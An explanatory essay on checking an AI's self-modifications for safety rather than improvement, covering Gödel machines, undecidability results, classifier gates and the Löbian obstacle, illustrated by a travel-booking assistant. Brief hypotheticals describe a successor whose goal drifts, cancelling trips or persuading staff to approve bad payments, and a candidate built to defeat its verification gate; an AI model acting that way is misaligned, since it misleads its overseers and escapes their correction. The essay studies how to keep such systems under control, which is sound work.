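# Verifying that an AI's self-modification is safe without verifying that it improves the AI's reasoning

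## What does it mean to check an upgrade for safety but not for improvement?

Self-modification is any change an AI system makes to its own code, design or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). It also includes building a new system that takes over from the old one. In either case, the system that exists after the change is the successor. When each successor helps to build the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

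AI already does part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks, according to company figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

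A person or procedure has to decide which of these changes to allow. Some people propose requiring a proof that the successor keeps the old system's goals and breaks no safety rule, but not a proof that it reasons better. They ask for less because nobody has managed to define "better" for a general reasoner in a form that a proof could use. Whether the successor reasons any better would be left to testing, judgement or luck.

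### An assistant that replaces its own planner

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that arranges travel for its staff. Its planning module takes a request and returns a list of steps: search for flights, compare them, book one, pay. The assistant writes a new planning module and proposes to install it.

A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it is installed. It compares the new module with a specification, a precise statement, checkable in principle, of what the system must or must not do. The specification might say, for example, that no payment leaves the account without an approval code from a member of staff. This rule is a safety invariant because it held under the old planner and must hold under the new one and every later one. Theorists use the term tiling for the persistence of a property along a chain of systems in which each approves the next.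 If the gate finds no proof that the new planner obeys the rule, the assistant keeps the old planner as its fallback, the known and harmless behaviour it returns to when a proof is missing.

A payment rule needs re-checking even when only the planner has changed, because safety machinery rests on assumptions about the system around it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots that learn by practice, gives the example of an updated controller whose behaviour exceeds what a safety guard assumed. The same could happen to the assistant if it has a filter that asks for approval of any payment above 500 euros. The filter works well while the planner pays for each trip in one go, but it fails if an updated planner pays in instalments of 400 euros because that is quicker.

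The stakes of a change depend on what it affects. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes a revision that lasts for a single task, an update that persists into later tasks, and a change to the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future updates. A new travel planner is an update that persists. If the assistant also uses the planner to decide which upgrades to attempt next, the change affects the upgrading process too. The survey also states an assumption behind the whole proposal, that a gain in performance does not establish that the system is still safe. A proof of safety is also no evidence that performance has improved.

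Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this picture into mathematics. At step n the system proposes a change. Write δₙ for the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the "true positive rate") for the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. A sound gate never accepts an unsafe change, so δₙ = 0 at every step. Soundness alone is cheap, because a gate that rejects everything has it. Scrivens therefore asks for two things at once:

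- the sum of all δₙ stays finite, so that the total risk has a limit;
- the sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so that the system never stops accepting changes.

The sum of the error probabilities matters because small errors add up. A gate that lets through one unsafe proposal in a hundred has about a 37% chance of stopping a hundred of them in a row. Scrivens compares gates that give proofs with gates that classify proposals by measurable features, in a setting where safe and unsafe proposals partly look alike. If the error probabilities over a million steps may add up to no more than 1, the classifier can accept about 87 safe changes out of a million. The proof-based gate can accept about 500,000, assuming, generously, that half of the safe changes have a proof. When Scrivens tested the proof-based gate on small adjustments to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes,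 and its soundness depended on estimated constants.

The safety proof that this gate searches for may need very little information about a change. Suppose the system's behaviour keeps a distance m from anything dangerous, and a change of size 1 in the parameters can shift the behaviour by at most L. Then every change smaller than m/L is safe, whatever its purpose. Scrivens describes the accepted changes as improvements, but the formal model sorts proposals only into safe and unsafe, so in effect it models checking for safety alone. It treats a harmless change that achieves nothing the same as a safe change that greatly improves the system.

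### The Gödel machine, which must prove that it gets better

The classic design on the other side is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) worked out in detail in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and possible proofs about them.

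The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine. These describe what each hardware instruction does, the machine's initial software (the proof searcher included), whatever its designers know about the environment, the rewards and costs of events, and a utility function u. In the standard version, u is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment t to the end of its life T:

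u = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

The machine may rewrite itself only after the searcher has proved a target theorem. This theorem compares two futures that differ in a single bit, the "switch bit", at a moment t₁ shortly ahead:

u(state at t₁ with switch bit 1) > u(state at t₁ with switch bit 0)

If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which may overwrite all of its software, including the proof searcher. If the bit is 0, the old code keeps running and continues to search for something better. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A rewrite passes only if switching to it is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber can call each accepted change globally optimal. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent. How far a system can establish that its own proofs are trustworthy is a separate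 problem, called the Löbian obstacle.

For the travel assistant, the theorem would require a proof that switching to the new planner leads to more expected reward over the rest of the assistant's lifetime than keeping the old planner and continuing to search.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version in which "≥" replaces ">", so the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This differs from checking only safety because it still compares the expected totals of two whole futures. A new planner that obeys every rule but runs slightly slower would fail the relaxed test. The test would also accept a planner that makes payments without approval, unless the utility function penalizes this enough.

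A Gödel machine can replace its own utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is useful by the standard of the current one, so the proof of improvement also protects the machine's goal. Without that proof, a safety check must explicitly require goal preservation, the invariant that the successor pursues the same goal as its predecessor.

### Why proofs of improvement are so hard to get

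Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The gain so plainly exceeds the small effort of installing the rewrite that the theorem can be proved without calculating either utility. Proving that a new planner is better is harder, because the answer depends on airlines, prices and the habits of the staff, and the axioms would have to describe all of these well enough to determine which planner earns more.

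Searching through all proofs in order of length also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries short programs that write proofs. Its running time is the best possible up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a particular proof-writing program fifty instructions long gets 1 in 10⁵⁰ of the searcher's time. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to do better, but only after finding a proof that justifies the change.

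Gödel's results also imply that some true statements cannot be proved from given axioms, so the machine has to skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That seems hasty, since engineers often install upgrades without a proof because trials went well, and remove them when the results disappoint. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm also worked this way, periodically undoing self-modifications that had not led to faster reward.

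A stronger theorem prover would help with the search for a proof, but someone would still have to choose the theorem. "This rewrite is better" can be stated formally in the Gödel machine only because its designers have fixed a utility function and assumptions about the environment, and they could have fixed others. Schmidhuber mentions worst-case performance and reward per unit of time as alternatives to the expected total. These measures can rank the same two planners differently. For example, one planner might find cheaper trips on average but strand a traveller once in ten thousand bookings, while another never strands anyone but needs ten times the computing power. "Reasons better" has no agreed formal statement because it doesn't specify the tasks, the environments or the resources allowed.

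Improvement is also hard to measure after the fact. METR spent eleven weeks on the much simpler question of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, and according to Lorica its answers ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR rated as most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents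 tackled the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but failed to notice when an approach had stopped working. One could argue either way about whether an agent that improves at the engineering but not at noticing such failures is a better reasoner, and a formal proof of improvement would need that question settled in advance.

### The argument for checking only safety

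The case for the weaker requirement runs as follows:

1. An upgrade that brings no gain costs little.
2. An upgrade that changes the goal or breaks a safety rule may cost everything.
3. So only the preservation of the goal and the safety rules needs proof.
4. Goals and safety rules can be specified where improvement cannot.

Steps 1 to 3 concern where proof is worth the effort, and step 4 is the claim that such a proof is possible. The company can still measure how well the new planner works. It can run both planners side by side for a month and keep the one that does better, as the success-story algorithm would. Under this argument, that comparison doesn't have to meet the standard of proof.

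Premise 2 is the least disputed, but the size of the possible loss depends on the system. A travel assistant that breaks its payment rule costs the company some money. The words "may cost everything" fit a system so capable and so well connected to the world that nobody can undo what it does after its goal has changed.

Premises 1 and 4 are the most disputed. Premise 1 is about upgrades that bring no gain, but a gate that doesn't test for improvement also admits upgrades that make the AI worse. If the new planner only books more expensive flights, someone will notice and reinstall the old one. The premise is plausible for losses like this, which are visible, moderate and reversible. It is much less plausible for a successor that follows every rule but misjudges the facts the rules apply to.

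The problem with premise 4 is that "do no harm" is no more precise than "reason better". In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions as varied as fewer vulnerabilities in computer systems, a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human good, and an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer attributes this variety to the different futures that the members had in mind. A defender of premise 4 can reply that a gate doesn't need a complete list, because each precise rule does some good by itself. But this is true only while the rule's words still refer to something in the successor's model of the world. They stop doing so in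 an ontological crisis, when the system has replaced the concepts that its rules use.

### Three kinds of invariant

"Goals and safety rules" covers three different requirements, and premise 4 is not equally believable for all of them.

One safety property a gate could check is that the upgrade leaves the goal unchanged. In a Gödel machine the goal is an explicit formula, so a gate can compare the formula before and after the change. A planner that learned from examples contains no such formula, and it is unclear what the gate should compare instead. Behaviour can also change a lot while the goal stays the same. If the assistant's goal is to cut the cost of travel, a more powerful planner with the same goal may discover that cancelling trips saves the most money.

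Another requirement is that the system never takes certain actions. The rule about approval codes is an example, and rules like it are the easiest to make precise. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, builds an agent system around the rule that no action reaches the outside world without a single-use token, which a control component issues for that action alone. Soni checked the rule in all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the system, then re-checked the same rule through six further releases that added new abilities. This is good evidence that one can state such a rule and keep it through a series of upgrades, at least in a small model. But the rule doesn't ensure that approved actions are wise. Even with a ban on unapproved payments, a planner whose goal has drifted could persuade the staff to approve bad ones.

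The remaining requirement is that people can still correct or stop the system. Soni also makes this requirement precise. Once a supervisor pauses or shuts down a process, that process takes no action in any later step. The system may tighten its own policy unaided, but only a person may loosen it. The system can propose changes only to policy rules, so it cannot rewrite the machinery that judges its proposals. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can rewrite any part of its software. But people also need to know when to intervene. Conitzer compares the overseer of a self-improving AI to a judge who must decide on bail for a defendant whom a system has given an opaque "high-risk" label. If experienced judges tend to defer to such a simple system, people may well approve an upgrade they do not understand because the AI argues that it is safe.

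This requirement can also conflict with goal preservation. Suppose the company notices the cancelled trips and wants to give the assistant a different goal. A gate that strictly enforces "the goal never changes" would block this repair as well as any corruption of the goal. The specification has to distinguish goal changes that the system makes from those that authorised people make. It also has to define who is authorised, and what counts as their decision when the assistant supplied the information they relied on.

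## Why might safety be easier to prove than better reasoning?

The argument's fourth premise was that designers can specify goals and safety rules where they cannot specify improvement. The best support for it comes from program verification, where researchers have long separated two kinds of requirement and used different methods to prove them. The main objection comes from computability theory, which studies what algorithms can decide.

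### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the correctness of a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For the travel assistant, "No payment leaves the account without an approval code" is a safety property, and "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Lamport later described these as generalizations of partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (the program stops), two older notions for programs with a single process.

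Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. Then:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P;
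- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

A safety violation therefore happens at a specific time. If the assistant pays without a code at 14:02, the run up to 14:02 already breaks the rule, and nothing the assistant does later can undo that. But no wait is long enough to show that liveness has failed, because a traveller who has waited a year for an answer may still get one tomorrow.

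"Does better in the long run" is even harder to prove. Suppose the company calls a planner good if it saves more than 10 euros per trip on average over an endless future. After any finite number of trips, the claim could still turn out to be true (if every later trip saves 20 euros) or false (if every later trip saves nothing), so the company can't prove or disprove it from a record of past trips. Even an ordinary liveness claim such as "this program stops" is easier, since one can at least confirm it once the program stops.

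The claim that a new planner is better than the old one also compares two systems. To judge it from experience, the company would need to know how much the old planner would have saved with the same travellers and prices, but it sees only what the new planner saved. Computer scientists call a requirement that concerns a whole set of runs at once a hyperproperty. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is an example, because no single run shows whether the program meets it.

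### How the two kinds of proof work

In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b messages, and another takes them out. If s counts the messages sent and r the messages received, the sender waits whenever s − r = b and the receiver waits whenever s − r = 0. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and b. To prove it, Lamport uses a slightly stronger claim, because the proof must also keep track of how far each process has got. He shows that this claim holds at the start and that every step either process can take preserves it. The two processes can interleave in too many ways to test, but the proof only has to cover the handful of steps written in the program.

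A proof of liveness needs a different idea, usually some quantity that falls as the program runs and cannot fall forever, such as the number of flights left to compare. It also needs more assumptions about the program's surroundings. Lamport's model allows runs in which the same process gets every turn. The safety proof still holds for these runs, but Lamport has to exclude them before proving that anything gets done. Similarly, proving that the travel assistant saves money requires assumptions about what airlines charge, which aren't needed to prove that it never pays without a code.

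Safety proofs also suit a system that changes itself, because an upgrade can count as one more step. In the simplest case of tiling, if the first planner obeys the rule, and every accepted upgrade preserves the rule and leaves the gate intact, then every later planner obeys the rule too.

However, the formal distinction between safety and liveness doesn't match the everyday distinction between avoiding harm and being useful. "Answers every request within five seconds" is formally a safety property, because a breach is visible as soon as the five seconds are over. Adding a deadline turns many other performance targets into safety properties too. Conversely, "the system eventually hands back control when someone asks" is a liveness property, although most people would call it a matter of safety. Goal preservation can also be hard to prove. If the gate cannot compare two written formulas for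 the goal, it has to compare how two systems would behave, which raises the same difficulty as proving improvement. The advantage of proving safety is clearest for bans on particular actions.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One can therefore split any full description of a good assistant into a part that prohibits certain behavior and a part that requires results, and prove only that the assistant satisfies the first. A planner that never does anything will satisfy most prohibitions, so the proposal needs another way to find out whether an upgrade is useful.

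### Rejecting whatever has no proof

The fallback makes the gate's task easier, because the gate can reject every upgrade that it fails to prove safe.

A footnote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) uses two registers (small memory cells) and payoffs of 20, 0 and −1000. A factoring task with the same registers and payoffs illustrates the value of being able to reject an answer. A machine receives a product of two primes, such as 8,051, and may write one number into each register. If the two numbers are both greater than 1 and multiply to 8,051, the payoff is 20. If the machine leaves both registers empty, the payoff is 0. Any other content earns −1000.

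Now suppose the machine proposes a successor with a new method of searching for factors. Before the successor writes anything, it multiplies its two candidates. If both are greater than 1 and the product is right, it writes both at once (here 83 and 97). Otherwise it leaves the registers empty. Those last lines of the program are enough to prove that the payoff is never −1000, however good or bad the search method is. Proving that the successor gets a higher payoff than its predecessor would require knowing how often each method succeeds in the time available, which depends on the numbers the machine will receive.

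The payoffs also show why a gate should be strict. If a successor skips the multiplication and its candidates are right with probability p, writing them down earns on average

20p − 1000(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than 1000/1020, or about 98%. A gate gives up at most 20 on each number by rejecting a good successor, but it can lose 1000 by accepting a bad one.

Three features make this case easy: a wrong answer is exactly defined, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one, and leaving the registers empty does no harm. When a task has the first two, a modest guarantee about performance can also be proved. A successor that runs the old search in full and then uses extra time for the new one will never find the factors less often than the old machine did. So safety looks easy to prove here partly because the answers are easy to check, which also helps in proving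 performance.

The third feature can fail even where safety is well defined, because rejecting unproved changes is only as safe as the fallback. If the old planner has a security flaw that the upgrade repairs, rejecting the upgrade leaves the flaw in place.

### Rice's theorem applies to safety too

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

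Given any program M and any input w, we can build a planner that runs M on w and, if that run finishes, pays someone without an approval code. This planner breaks the payment rule exactly when M halts on w. A gate that correctly sorted all planners into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can do that.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that modify themselves. Let Φ be an update rule that takes a program x and returns its successor Φ(x). For a property P, the update preserves the status of x if x and Φ(x) both have P or both lack it. As long as Φ treats programs with the same behaviour alike, whether it preserves a program's status depends only on what the program computes, so Rice's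 theorem applies to this property too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem as stated assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe, but such a program obeys a ban like the payment rule. This is easy to fix, because Rice's theorem needs only one program whose status the update preserves and one whose status it changes.

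A more serious gap between the theorem and the first conclusion is that the theorem is about an algorithm that must handle all programs, while the conclusion is about programs already known to be safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one to input 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so if a program is known to be safe, the answer to whether the updated program is safe is always no.

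The conclusion still holds under a different update rule. Suppose the current planner never pays anybody and, given a number n, only reports whether M halts on w within n steps. The update produces a successor that checks these reports for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, and pays without a code once one is positive. The current planner is certainly safe, and the successor is safe exactly if M never halts on w. So knowing that the current system is safe does not always make the safety of its successor decidable. But this holds for particular update rules, and a designer has some choice about which to allow.

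Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can in principle certify a single, fixed, finite system, although in the worst case the search takes far too long. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but no machine could go through them all. Certifying a system for all possible finite hardware is again undecidable. A gate usually has to check one successor on known hardware, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation the check requires.

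Gumbau Mezquita also shows that for any test suite there is a successor that behaves properly on the tested inputs and badly on all the others. Gumbau Mezquita extends this limit on testing to every checker that must finish in finite time, arguing that such a checker can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour. But a checker can also read the program. Lamport's proof about the buffer covers infinitely many runs without observing any of them.

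### A matching limit for improvement

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for gates that certify improvement in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Their gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and must always stop with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. They show that no gate can be both, even for a simple score. Under this score, a program gets 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

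The proof constructs a candidate that the gate misjudges. Suppose p scores 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate and runs it on q itself. If the verdict is "accept", q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than p. If the verdict is "reject", q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text as q does.

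Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They then show that several ways of weakening or changing the gate do not help:

- A procedure that only has to find some improvement in a list of proposals, without judging each one, fails as well, because the program that generates the list can contain a candidate of the same kind.
- A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time fails, because a deterministic program could simulate all its coin tosses and take the majority verdict.
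- Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for anyone to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

A gate that consults a person falls outside the theorem, which covers only automatic procedures.

The same trick defeats a safety gate. Suppose the candidate is a planner that computes the gate's verdict on itself, pays without a code if the gate accepts it, and does nothing if the gate rejects it. A sound gate has to reject this planner, which is then harmless because it does nothing. Whether it checks for safety or improvement, a gate that always reaches a verdict cannot accept every good change and no bad one. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to prove safety rather than improvement.

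Giving up completeness also works for both safety and improvement. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that accepts a candidate only when it comes with a valid proof of improvement, and they name the Gödel machine as the standard design. Such a gate is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements. A gate that requires proofs of safety likewise misses infinitely many harmless programs, because a procedure can list all the programs that have a safety proof in a given system, but no procedure can list all the programs that never break the payment rule.

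The two targets differ in computability, even though Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always answers correctly for either. An unsafe planner will break the rule if it is run on the right inputs for long enough. So some procedure can eventually expose every unsafe planner, although none can eventually confirm every safe one. For "saves more than 10 euros per trip in the long run", no procedure can eventually confirm every planner that meets the target or expose every planner that doesn't.

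This difference matters for monitors that watch a program while it runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, classifies security policies by the mechanisms that can enforce them, such as monitoring a program's execution or rewriting the program beforehand. A monitor can enforce the payment rule on an unverified planner by blocking the forbidden payment when the planner attempts it. It can't stop a planner from being worse in the long run, because there is no corresponding moment at which to intervene.

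Moser and colleagues regain a guarantee of improvement by setting limits. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can run every proposal and pick one that scores higher. The guarantee covers only this limited score, and the true score may fall. For example, a program might solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit. Each upgrade makes it fast enough on one more task but makes it give up on another. After five upgrades, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it eventually solves has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit. A safety test with a time limit can likewise miss a violation that occurs just after the test ends. An invariance proof avoids this because it covers every later step.

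### Admitting only programs that a checker can handle

Rice's theorem applies to a gate that must judge every possible program. A designer can avoid that task by admitting only programs written in a form that makes the rule easy to check.

For the travel assistant, the designer could deny the planner direct access to the bank. The planner could only send requests to a small payment routine, which pays nothing without an approval code. For each upgrade, the gate checks that the new planner has no other route to the bank and that the routine is unchanged. If the designer chooses the programming language well, both checks concern the text of the program, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. Together, the checks imply the rule about behaviour, however the rest of the planner is written.

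This example suggests that a system can keep its certificate while it continues to change. The planner can go on acquiring new behaviour with each upgrade indefinitely, and the payment rule still holds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about self-modification may no longer apply if the update rule permits only a fixed set of transformations, though the system then loses some of its capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses depends on the rule. The payment rule excludes only planners that would pay by another route, but a rule about how the planner may reason could exclude most of the useful ones.

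Designers can also ask the system to supply a proof with each proposed change. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check one line by line, so the checker can stay small and fixed while the systems that submit proofs become more capable. This weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that anything able to supervise a general AI must be a general AI and so must need its own supervisor. The argument has force against a supervisor that must judge arbitrary behaviour unaided, but less against a proof checker, which only has to check the steps of a proof. However, requiring proofs means rejecting harmless changes whose proofs are too long or too hard to find, and a system may struggle to prove anything about a successor whose decisions it cannot predict.

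One could also restrict programs to make improvement provable. Moser and colleagues mention update languages in which the effect of a change on the score is decidable. For example, a designer might admit only rewrites that provably give the same results in fewer steps. Every accepted change would then be an improvement, but the planner could never find a better itinerary than it finds today. This restriction excludes new ideas, whereas the payment routine allows them because the payment rule applies only when the planner deals with the bank.

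This is the best case for premise 4. When a rule concerns a narrow channel between the system and the world, a designer can guard the channel without understanding the reasoning behind it. "Reasons better" has no such channel, but neither do some of the rules people care about most. "Does not manipulate the staff," for example, applies to every message the assistant sends, and no small routine can detect manipulation as reliably as the payment routine detects a missing code.

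### What an estimate costs compared with a proof

Many practical gates are classifiers, which estimate whether a change is safe instead of proving it. Scrivens derives a limit that links a classifier's rate of false acceptances, δ, to its rate of useful ones, TPR:

TPR ≤ C · δ^β, with β between 0 and 1

The constants depend on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap. If the features of the two groups follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, C is about 2.7 and β is 2/3. The gate can then accept at most 2.7% of safe changes at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, and at most 0.027% at a rate of one in a million.

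Scrivens's figure of about 87 accepted changes in a million comes from a more exact calculation with the same two curves. If the expected number of false acceptances over a million steps may not exceed 1, the gate can allow a δ of one in a million at each step. The threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe group, or 3.75 above the centre of the safe group, and only about 87 in a million safe changes lie above it. The total accepted is about 9 for a hundred steps and about 33 for ten thousand, so taking a hundred times as many steps adds few useful changes.

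These limits have exceptions, several of which Scrivens lists. If δ shrinks like a power of the step number, such as 1/n², a classifier with finite total risk can accept only a finite number of useful changes over an unlimited future. If δ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the best classifier may be able to keep accepting changes forever with finite total risk. The limits also do not apply when safe and unsafe changes do not overlap, which a designer can try to achieve by admitting only checkable programs. For a deployment of a hundred steps or fewer, a classifier may be good enough.

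The inequality is not specific to safety. If the two groups are relabelled "improves the system" and "does not", the same limit applies to a classifier that detects improvements. The difference is how much harm a mistake does. A company that can reverse a useless upgrade does not need to keep the lifetime total of useless upgrades below 1, so it can use a looser threshold and accept far more of the good ones. This supports using proof for safety and estimates for improvement, as the original argument does, as long as mistakes about improvement do little harm.

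The GPT-2 experiment is much weaker evidence for that division. Scrivens fine-tuned the model and defined a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its level of 16.3 after fine-tuning. To estimate how fast perplexity could rise, Scrivens probed 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a permitted distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53, half the overall size of the weights being adjusted. All 50 random changes tested within this distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it.

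The accepted changes also had very little effect. They reduced the margin from 16.31 to 16.26 at the lowest, so perplexity rose by at most about 0.05. The proof-based gate accepts only settings close to a verified starting point. It can accept such changes forever, but the system will stay near that point unless someone verifies a new one further along. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, Scrivens's formula allows roughly two steps of fine-tuning before someone must verify a new starting point.

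Scrivens's theory assumes an oracle that correctly identifies which changes are safe, so it takes premise 4 for granted. In the GPT-2 test, the safety rule was a limit on how much worse the model could get at its task. Scrivens could state that limit exactly because a computer can calculate perplexity. To use the same method, the designers of the travel assistant would need a comparable number for the harm a planner can do, and a reliable bound on how fast that number rises as the planner changes.

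## Can a system prove that a successor it cannot predict will keep the rules?

The payment routine protects the company's money whatever the planner does, because the planner has no other way to pay. Many other rules have no such routine to enforce them, so whether a successor keeps them depends on its decisions. A useful successor will make decisions that its predecessor could not have worked out in advance, since a planner whose bookings were all predictable would offer little beyond speed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore propose the "Vingean principle", that a system should be able to approve a successor from general facts about how it makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be.

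The old system might know that its successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. To conclude that the successor is safe, the old system must also know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both systems use the same axioms, the old system cannot prove this, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, and it remains even when the check on a self-modification no longer requires better reasoning.

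### A program that must accept chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by cousin_it, reduces the problem to two questions. Someone either offers a program X some chocolate, or gives it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. Saying yes to chocolate is the safety invariant. A successor doesn't have to be cleverer or faster than X, so X only has to check for safety.

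X can consult an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which can also describe how programs behave. The oracle removes every practical limit on the search for proofs. Three simple programs all say yes to chocolate and differ only in the successors they accept:

- One accepts no successor. It wins, but it can never upgrade.
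- Another accepts only an exact copy of itself. It also wins, but it rejects a successor that differs by a single comment in the code.
- A third accepts any Y that arithmetic proves to be a winner. It wins and accepts many different programs, but it rejects its own copy.

The natural rule for a gate is to accept whatever is provably safe, so it is a real problem that a gate following this rule cannot approve itself. Anyone who trusts arithmetic can see that such a gate is safe, but its safety cannot be proved within arithmetic.

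A relative test, in which X accepts Y if arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", also fails. X does accept itself, because the statement is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every loser, including programs that refuse chocolate at once. Löb's theorem explains both this failure and the earlier one.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. The statement □φ → φ then means that if T proves φ, φ is true. Löb's theorem is:

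if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

T can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only if it can prove φ itself. So a system cannot get this guarantee for statements that a successor may or may not prove later, which is where it most needs it.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, constructed so that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → φ. T also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L. So T proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning too, which gives T ⊢ □L → □φ.
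2. Now suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is the falsehood 0 = 1, then □φ → φ states that T is consistent. The theorem then implies that T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The relative test accepts losers because of Löb's theorem. Let φ be "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and suppose arithmetic proves φ. Then X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and φ is true. This argument can be carried out in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The argument assumed nothing about Y, so X accepts every program, including losers. X is therefore a loser, and φ is true only because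 its "if" part is false.

*Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) explains why the program that accepts provable winners cannot approve itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that this program is a winner. Arithmetic would then prove, for every Y, that if Y is provably a winner then Y is a winner. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic would prove that Y is a winner. But arithmetic also proves that Y is a loser, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

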